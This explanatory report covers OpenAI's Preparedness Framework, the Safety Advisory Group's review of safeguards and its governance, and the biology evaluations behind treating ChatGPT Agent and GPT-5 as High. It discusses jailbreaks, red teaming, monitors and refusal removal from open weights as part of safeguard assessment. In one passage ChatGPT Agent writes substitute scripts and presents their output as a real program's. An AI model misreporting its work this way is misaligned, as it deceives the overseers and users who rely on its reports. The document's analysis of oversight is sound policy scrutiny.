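# OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Safeguards for Models Treated as High in Biology

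## The Preparedness Framework and the High threshold in biology

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for checking whether its AI models could help someone cause a catastrophe and deciding what protections a model needs before public release. OpenAI adopted the policy voluntarily, publishing a beta version in December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), oversees the framework and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. In the summer of 2025, the group had to judge for the first time whether safeguards were good enough to release models that OpenAI was treating as dangerous in biology. It found the safeguards sufficient for ChatGPT Agent in July and for GPT-5 in August.

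### What OpenAI counts as severe harm

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI limited the framework to harms on this scale so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to the rest of its safety work.

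For each release the framework covers, OpenAI measures three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible causal route to the harm, the capability behind it must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.

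### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

In biology, a model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same person could do given unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so OpenAI can't exempt a model on the ground that rival chatbots are already just as helpful. A "novice" is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes people who have never studied any science. At this level, OpenAI fears that terrorist groups and lone attackers would succeed more often with existing biological or chemical agents.

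People in the field call the extra ability a person gains from a model *uplift*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sketches how one might measure it. Some participants attempt a task with only a search engine, others with a search engine and the model, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class (high mortality, easy transmission). It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI says such a new threat could kill millions of people.

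The category's name also includes chemistry, but OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both fields.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before anyone outside the company gets the model. It must also have security controls in place while it is still developing the model, because a thief who copied the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without any of OpenAI's safeguards. The controls on OpenAI's list are mostly good corporate security practices, strictly applied. They include limiting access to staff who need it, multi-factor logins, requiring more than one person to approve changes to critical systems, on-call staff around the clock, and outside audits. Apart from these security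 controls, the guidelines for High in biology don't limit further training or internal use. The cybersecurity guidelines are stricter about internal use and call for safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) before it is used on a large scale inside the company.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and its guideline is to "halt further development" until it has. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model at the time and expected to revise the framework before building one.

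OpenAI does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize", such as a maximum probability of an attack or a permitted number of successful break-ins. The release of a model at High therefore depends on whether a group of people find the evidence about its safeguards convincing.

### From risk scores to two reports

That reliance on judgment is newer than the framework. The beta version of 18 December 2023 created SAG and set a more mechanical test. OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). It gave the model two ratings in each area, one before "mitigations" (protections such as training the model to refuse) and one after. For the second, it would rerun the tests on the protected model. OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating was medium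 or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

In one of the beta's examples, a newly trained model rates "high" in persuasion. SAG accepts the evidence, which blocks release of the unprotected model and starts security work. The staff propose protections, SAG and the leadership agree to them, and the testers run the evaluations again. The protected model now rates "medium". An outside auditor confirms the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the model.

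*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the beta, welcomed the policy and judged it better than expected, but said it was vague in several places and set the Critical thresholds too high. OpenAI was still using the vocabulary of risk levels more than a year later, when it described SAG as a body that evaluates "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies" in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

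Version 2 dropped the second rating. In its change log, OpenAI calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and says it will instead assess each safeguard and how well it works. It doesn't explain the flaw, but two problems are fairly clear. First, a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test that asks dangerous questions plainly, and testers learn little from the low score about what happens when someone uses a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around the refusals. (A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable method that works across many harmful requests, which makes it a more serious find.) OpenAI did say in the beta that it would test protected models under the worst conditions it knew of. Second, some protections don't affect a model's test score. The beta itself suggested limiting a release to trusted users as a possible mitigation, which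 might cut the risk a great deal without changing the model's answers to any test question.

So OpenAI split the question in two. A *Capabilities Report* covers what the model can do. To estimate how much a determined adversary could get from the model, OpenAI tests a *helpful-only model*, a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, using the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

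A *Safeguards Report* should set out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each of them, the evidence that those safeguards work, any notable limitations in that evidence, and the *residual risk*, meaning the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place. Much of the evidence comes from *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. SAG reviews both reports before it advises the leadership. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that its adoption of the two reports parallels the updated Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival developer.

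Until April 2025, according to OpenAI, its models had been weak enough to release safely in these areas even without safeguards. It now believed it was close to building systems that could create a real risk of severe harm. From then on, the safety of a release would depend on whether the safeguards worked, and OpenAI needed a way to show that they did. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard renamed and the Safeguards Report as new.

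### What the rewrite loosened

The thresholds in biology moved as well. The table gives the old and new definitions in condensed form.

| Level | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | An expert can develop a new threat with the model's help, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field can create a CBRN threat | A novice with a basic technical background can create a known biological or chemical threat |
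| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or the model can complete the whole process without a human | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole process without a human |

Version 2 drops two clauses from the 2023 framework. Under the first, a model was Critical if it could guide a complete layperson through making a known weapon. Under version 2 the same model would presumably be High, because it could also help a novice, and OpenAI may release a High model once the safeguards are sufficient. Under the second, a model was High if it could help experts devise a new but weaker threat. OpenAI called this a leading indicator of catastrophic new threats, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. Version 2 has no threshold for it. The change log lists neither change,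 though the first fits the new scheme, in which High is for existing dangers made worse and Critical is for new ones.

Press coverage at the time focused on the release rule. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps, having earlier promised to release nothing above medium. This is accurate but slightly overstates the contrast, because the old ceiling applied to the rating *after* mitigations. Even under the beta, OpenAI could release a model with high-risk abilities once it had added enough protection. As I read the two texts, the larger change is in how OpenAI has to show that the protection is enough.

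A reasoned judgment on each safeguard can use much better evidence than a fixed ceiling on a score, which was a poor measure. But outsiders can no longer see what is required, because there is no published pass mark.

Critics also objected to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the framework updated but complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given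 further training for a particular purpose). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies changing their standards just as their systems approach them. None of the three was talking about biology in particular, but Bogen's worry applies to the two clauses that disappeared from the table above.

### The two releases

OpenAI first applied the new rules to a High release in biology three months later. The public evidence for what it did comes mainly from its *system cards*, which it publishes with its models to report on tests and safeguards. For a model that OpenAI treats as High in biology, the card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report but omits details that might help an attacker.

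OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can do multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had "classified" as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is more guarded, stating that OpenAI had decided to "treat" the launch as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

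GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. It is a set of models with a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High label to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, again as a precaution. GPT-5 was also the first model with this label that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own products, so the person typing a question might be another company's customer and unknown to OpenAI. OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2026 but still uses the label, and in August 2026 it treated its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models as High in biology.

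## How the group reviews a Safeguards Report, and who decides

SAG reviews a planned release in two stages. It first judges how capable the model is. If it treats the model as High, it then judges whether the safeguards are good enough for that release. At both stages SAG makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and the board of directors can reverse those decisions.

### From a capability finding to a set of safeguards

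Before a release, OpenAI runs the model through automated tests it calls "scalable evaluations". Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how SAG interprets them.

SAG can respond in three ways. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend that OpenAI implement and assess the corresponding safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model isn't High and recommend nothing further. Or it can ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as red teaming by human experts, a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organization. SAG has to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and not just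 the scores. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

OpenAI's staff choose the safeguards in three steps. First, they list the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm. Second, they identify safeguards that would address each of these pathways. Third, they choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a minimum result, which OpenAI calls an "efficacy threshold". In an invented example, the pathway might be a novice asking the model why a step in a dangerous procedure keeps failing. The safeguard might be a monitor that blocks answers to such questions, the measure might be the share of test conversations in which it does so, and the efficacy threshold might be 95%.

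OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users under three claims. "Robustness" means that users can't get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks. "Usage monitoring" means that automated systems and staff catch people who do get help before they can cause harm on an unacceptable scale. "Trust-based access" means that only people who won't misuse the model can use it. OpenAI may rely on just one of these claims for a given pathway if the evidence is good enough. So a model that people can sometimes jailbreak may still pass if OpenAI can show that it would catch those people in time. The measures OpenAI suggests include how much effort red-teamers need for each success, how long OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, and how successfully red-teamers can create multiple accounts without being detected.

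The framework's closest equivalent to a pass mark is its efficacy thresholds, which OpenAI chooses case by case. The framework gives no values for them and no rule for combining them, so SAG has to judge how likely the safeguards are to fail together. Suppose a model refuses nine in ten dangerous requests, and a monitor catches nine in ten of those the model answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, one request in a hundred gets through. If the same trick defeats both, the figure is closer to one in ten.

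A list of plausible pathways also covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. The 2023 beta included a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", which version 2 leaves out. A broad safeguard, such as a monitor on every conversation about biology, would give some protection against an unlisted attack, but OpenAI wouldn't have measured how much.

The Safeguards Report covers the pathways, the safeguards, the test results, the assessment of residual risk, and any notable limitations in the evidence. SAG relies heavily on the stated limitations because it sees the evidence mostly through documents that colleagues have compiled.

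### What SAG weighs and what it can conclude

SAG bases its judgment on four inputs:

- the model's level of capability, from the Capabilities Report
- the risks of severe harm that come with that capability, as set out in OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might cause the harm and how), with advice from experts where needed
- the safeguards and their effectiveness, from the Safeguards Report
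- the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, taking into account any public evidence of the safeguards on them

Rival chatbots can therefore affect whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, although they don't affect whether the model counts as High. This is defensible, because the harm a safeguard prevents depends on what else an attacker could use. But the same safeguards on the same model could fail the review one year and pass the next only because other companies had released something dangerous in between.

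SAG can reach one of three conclusions. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it can recommend release, as it did for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend better safeguards or different conditions of release, such as offering the model to fewer people.

This wording puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, because SAG has to be confident that the safeguards are sufficient. But SAG can't simply recommend that OpenAI withhold the model. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it is meant to propose changes that would make them sufficient, and it "will strive" to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. It could presumably propose conditions so demanding that OpenAI would abandon the release,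 but the framework steers it towards finding a way to go ahead.

SAG's conclusion also applies only to the deployment it reviewed. If OpenAI later published the model's weights, for example, the conclusion would no longer apply, because nobody could monitor what people did with their own copies.

### When another developer is less careful

A clause under the framework's heading "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its requirements after another developer's careless release. If a rival released a model that could help novices make known biological weapons and put few protections around it, people whom OpenAI's safeguards turned away could use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent less harm while still inconveniencing as many legitimate biologists.

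Once it has confirmed the facts, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in that capability area only if the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and the safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also share information to validate the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a danger is widely available, almost any one company's relaxation adds little to it. Several companies could each reason this way in turn. The requirement to stay more protective sets a floor, but the least careful developer determines its height. If safeguards could be rated out of ten, and OpenAI's were at eight when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at three, OpenAI could drop to four and still comply. Real safeguards are also harder to compare than numbers,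 since one company may have better refusals and another better monitoring, and each could sincerely believe that the other was the careless one.

Public acknowledgement is the condition outsiders can most easily check. OpenAI would have to admit that it had lowered its standards, and a company that expects embarrassment may decide against the change. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to name the other developer, but sharing information on how the two sets of safeguards compare would be hard without naming it.

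SAG considers the baseline risk from other developers' models every time it assesses safeguards, not only under this clause. The framework doesn't specify how much weight SAG can give that risk before OpenAI has in effect "adjusted" its requirements and must announce the change publicly. SAG could therefore find somewhat weaker safeguards sufficient, partly because of what rivals had released, without anyone invoking the clause.

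### Who sits on SAG, and who can overrule it

SAG is "an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", so its members work for the company whose releases they review. The chief executive or the chief executive's designee, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", appoints the members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and also appoints the chair. The chair makes any final decisions needed for the group, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. The framework doesn't set the number of members or a voting rule, and it doesn't require any member to know biology.

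OpenAI doesn't name the group's members in the framework. A company spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, had been leading the group for two months, but there appears to be no public list of the other members. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who reviewed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 included biosecurity specialists, or whether any were also responsible for releasing products on time.

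The table shows how the framework divides the decisions.

| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model? | SAG, in ambiguous cases |
| Which threat models does OpenAI plan against? | SAG reviews and approves them |
| Has the model reached High or Critical? | SAG makes a determination; its recommendations go to Leadership |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | SAG makes an assessment; its recommendations go to Leadership |
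| Will OpenAI accept the residual risk and release the model? | Leadership |
| Who sits on SAG, and who chairs it? | Leadership |
| What resources does the work receive? | Leadership |
| Should the framework itself change? | Leadership, after a recommendation from SAG |
| Does Leadership's decision stand? | The board can reverse it |

Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging the debate. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since SAG could otherwise delay a release indefinitely by requesting more evaluations, but a deadline would have prevented that. The current rule lets Leadership go ahead without ever asking SAG for its view. OpenAI didn't need so broad an exemption for emergencies, because the framework already has a fast track under which SAG processes a report urgently.

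Leadership's control over resources also matters, because SAG can only weigh the evidence that staff have the time and people to produce. OpenAI's preparedness team has assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. The framework would have allowed Leadership to disband the team, because it sets no minimum level of staffing.

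### The board and the attorneys general

The board works mainly through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the framework, the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from Leadership. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't oblige Leadership to tell the committee when it has overruled SAG or acted without it, so the committee would have to find out some other way before it could object.

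The committee's powers gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, was turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that the nonprofit would control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities in their states, and each agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

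The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the SSC require mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. This goes further than the framework, which mentions only the full board as able to reverse a decision. The committee can now act alone to stop a model that SAG has cleared and Leadership has approved, or one that scored too low for SAG to require any safeguards.

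The California agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

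OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before it signed these agreements, but the committee could probably have stopped either release. The California text describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" and traces the committee's authority to a board resolution of September 2024. Kolter likewise told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the existing position. The extent of the committee's authority is hard to check because OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that tracks the company's compliance.

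Opinions differed on whether the committee would use its powers. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give it a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he had seen no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

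Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. The testimony is good evidence against the strongest form of Weissman's claim. It doesn't show whether the committee has ever disagreed with Leadership about biological safeguards, or reinstated a SAG recommendation that Leadership had rejected.

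The committee's capacity is also a concern. Not For Private Gain points out that all its members are part-time directors, and found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight. At the time, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joins the committee and will observe the corporation's board without a vote. His appointment makes the committee more independent and more technically knowledgeable, but the committee still has to rely largely on what OpenAI's staff tell it.

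### How much the procedure guarantees

The most systematic critique of this design comes from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They borrowed a method from the study of "affordances", the actions that an object makes possible or difficult for its users. They classified each of the framework's provisions for Leadership, SAG and the SSC by whether it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. In this scheme, only demands and refusals are impossible to work around.

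They classed many provisions as requests and none as demands. The only provision for the three bodies that they placed in either of the strongest classes was a refusal, which prevents SAG from blocking Leadership. By their reading, the framework also does not guarantee SAG the resources, independence or time it would need for a thorough evaluation.

Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. They also say that the chief executive helps lead the SSC, citing a May 2024 announcement in which OpenAI (2024) named Sam Altman as one of the committee's leaders. This was out of date when they wrote, because OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that Altman was no longer a member and that Kolter would be the chair. However, Altman still sits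 on the board that would have to reverse his decisions.

Their central point still holds after these corrections. The framework lets the board intervene but doesn't require it to, and it gives SAG no power to stop anything. They also point out that when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he was back within days. A formal right to overrule a chief executive is worth less if employees and investors will side with the chief executive.

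The agreements with the attorneys general address part of the objection, since they came after the study and are more than a statement of intent. Under the California agreement, a San Francisco court can hear disputes, and OpenAI can't withdraw without the state's written consent. But the agreement protects the authority of the SSC and contains nothing about SAG, the Safeguards Report or the standard that safeguards must meet. OpenAI could apparently dissolve SAG without breaking the agreement, although doing so would break its own policy.

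In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI, and with the European Union's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow this framework, but the framework, like the earlier document, omits SAG's responsibility for deciding whether models have crossed thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient. If that reading is right, the procedure OpenAI used for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 is still largely voluntary.

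Some of OpenAI's internal rules make it harder for Leadership to ignore SAG quietly, because there should be a record of SAG's advice and staff could find out about it. OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives and SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Anyone who suspects a violation can report it, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

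These provisions could deter a chief executive who cares about the trust of the company's researchers, many of whom could easily find work elsewhere, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a release in time. Employees have to know there is something to ask about, and in biology OpenAI might well withhold the most important details as too sensitive. The promise to document reasoning also covers SAG but not Leadership, although OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

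Outside checks depend even more on OpenAI's choices. SAG "may opt" to get an independent expert opinion on the evidence. OpenAI will have third parties test its safeguards if it deems this warranted and high-quality testing is available. There are fair reasons for these qualifications, because few organizations can safely test a model's help with biological weapons. But if OpenAI were in a hurry, it could skip both checks and still comply with its policy.

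Some critics would prefer that any one of several independent bodies could stop a release. OpenAI has been closer to this since the agreements of October 2025, under which either Leadership or the SSC can block a model. SAG has no veto, even though its members probably know the evidence best. If it had one, SAG alone could hold back a useful model by being overcautious, but the board could be allowed to overrule it publicly.

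OpenAI's handling of a later model shows how its rules can lag behind events. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it built a Critical model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had started a rewrite after a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in the meantime, but Not For Private Gain objected that the framework still contained no standards for a Critical model and that OpenAI was improvising its protections. The case concerned cybersecurity, but the same people decide biology cases under the same rules.

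OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider system in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to public release. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. The 2025 framework listed reviewing every covered release among SAG's responsibilities. The looser wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions, many of them far from any release, but it leaves unclear which ones SAG must still review.

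## Why ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were treated as High

SAG recommended treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and OpenAI did so. Three weeks later, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High too. Since OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that either model had crossed the threshold, it justified both decisions as precautions.

### Two reasons for caution

OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. In treating it as High, OpenAI reasoned that each recent gain might look minor in isolation, but several together could bring a model to the High threshold.

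This guards against missing a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a test has a margin of error of five points, and each new model scores two points higher than the last. No single comparison would show a clear change, but the scores would rise ten points over five releases. A company that only checked whether each model was much more dangerous than its predecessor might never apply its safeguards.

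A month before ChatGPT Agent launched, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High. OpenAI had released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025 and judged it to be below the threshold.

OpenAI gave a different reason for treating GPT-5 as High. The company wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it was applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates, which might be more capable. If an update did cross the threshold, the protections would already be running. This reasoning would hold even if OpenAI were fairly sure that GPT-5 itself was below High.

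### The evidence on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI tests the model on knowledge and skills that a novice would need to make a dangerous pathogen, and compares the scores with those of trained scientists. It does this because it can't responsibly test whether a novice could make one with the model's help.

One of these tests, ProtocolQA, measures whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organization FutureHouse and made them open-ended, which is harder. In each question, the model gets a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, along with a description of the result, and must say how to fix the procedure. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI puts their consensus baseline at 54%. The helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent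 outscored every other model OpenAI tested but scored below both figures.

ProtocolQA mattered more than the other biology tests because it was the only one o3 had not passed. METR (2025), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 beat the expert baselines on the other three. OpenAI originally reported that o3 with web browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, one point above the median expert. It lowered the score after further work to remove contamination, which occurs when a model can look up an answer instead of working it out. Each of the 108 questions is worth about one percentage point, so o3 fell only a handful of answers short of the expert baseline.

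Another test covers *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents, and never published it, so models can't find the answers online. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. The 80th-percentile PhD expert scored 63%, and the consensus baseline was 80%. ChatGPT Agent scored between the two, but so did the older models in the comparison.

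A set of 350 virology questions, many of which relied on images, was even less informative. ChatGPT Agent did no better than its predecessors, and every model tested beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not treated as High. Either the test is weak evidence of whether a model has crossed the High threshold, or OpenAI's models had crossed it long before ChatGPT Agent.

The clearest sign of progress came from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only model and found it roughly as capable as o3, except that it was better at tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. SecureBio chose ten questions from its World-Class Biology test, which covers expertise that few scientists have. ChatGPT Agent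 answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

The gap is large, but the sample is very small, and SecureBio had picked questions that depend on literature searches and that o3 usually gets wrong. This suited a test of whether the new model could do things the old one couldn't, but it favours the new model. On 15 hard virology questions, ChatGPT Agent failed just as o3 had. It scored lower than o3 on two further tests, but something in the product appeared to change during the testing, and the agent began answering after a few seconds instead of searching at length. In another task, it couldn't get a biological design program to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

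Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts provided the evidence most directly relevant to the definition of High. Each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only model and rated how much it would help different kinds of people. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on knowledge questions but was weaker at carrying out tasks with software.

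The experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most, because the model could compress days of reading into minutes. They thought someone with less experience, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need laboratory skills and good judgment. The model also made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars, but the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

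Such an undergraduate is a "novice" under OpenAI's definition, so the experts' doubts were about the kind of person the threshold describes. But the experts were predicting how novices would do and had not watched any try.

### The evidence on GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI added a test called TroubleshootingBench. PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, in which a realistic mistake spoils the experiment. The answers to these 156 questions shouldn't be available online. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. GPT-5 scored higher than any other model, but only one percentage point above o3, which had fallen short of the threshold.

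On the older tests, ChatGPT Agent still had the best score on ProtocolQA and o3 had the best score on tacit knowledge, both ahead of GPT-5. OpenAI had switched to a harder version of the virology test, in which a question can have several correct answers. The median expert scored 22.1% on it, and every model scored higher.

SecureBio also compared GPT-5 with o3. The table shows average scores over ten runs. The human experts answered questions chosen to match their specialties.

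| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not reported |

SecureBio's longer tasks showed the same pattern. On a task that involved designing DNA for virology work, the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 scored 0.825 and 0.830.

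The helpful-only version of GPT-5 sometimes did worse than the ordinary one. On the human pathogen test it scored 42.9%, almost 11 points lower, and o3 showed a similar drop. The helpful-only version is meant to reveal a model's full ability, so these drops are another reason to read the scores as a lower bound.

These results don't suggest that GPT-5 is clearly more capable than o3 in biology. This fits OpenAI's stated reason for treating it as High, which put organizational readiness first. If OpenAI had strong evidence of a dangerous new capability, it would very likely have led with that.

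### The model that stayed below High

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that SAG had judged to be below High. Anyone can download its weights and train it further, including to remove its refusals, and OpenAI can't take the model back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore considers how dangerous an attacker could make it.

To find out, OpenAI trained its own version to be as capable as possible in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the imagined attacker as technically skilled, with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and below the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. It also couldn't read images, which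 limits its use in a laboratory. SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach High.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people much that other open models didn't already offer. It compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most tests at least one of them scored about as well. The comparison helps in judging how much harm the release could add, but doesn't affect whether the model counts as High.

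SAG's findings on capability are consistent. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, which was also below High, and OpenAI never claimed that GPT-5 had definitely reached High. But OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution and didn't do the same for gpt-oss, even though mistakes with an open model are harder to reverse.

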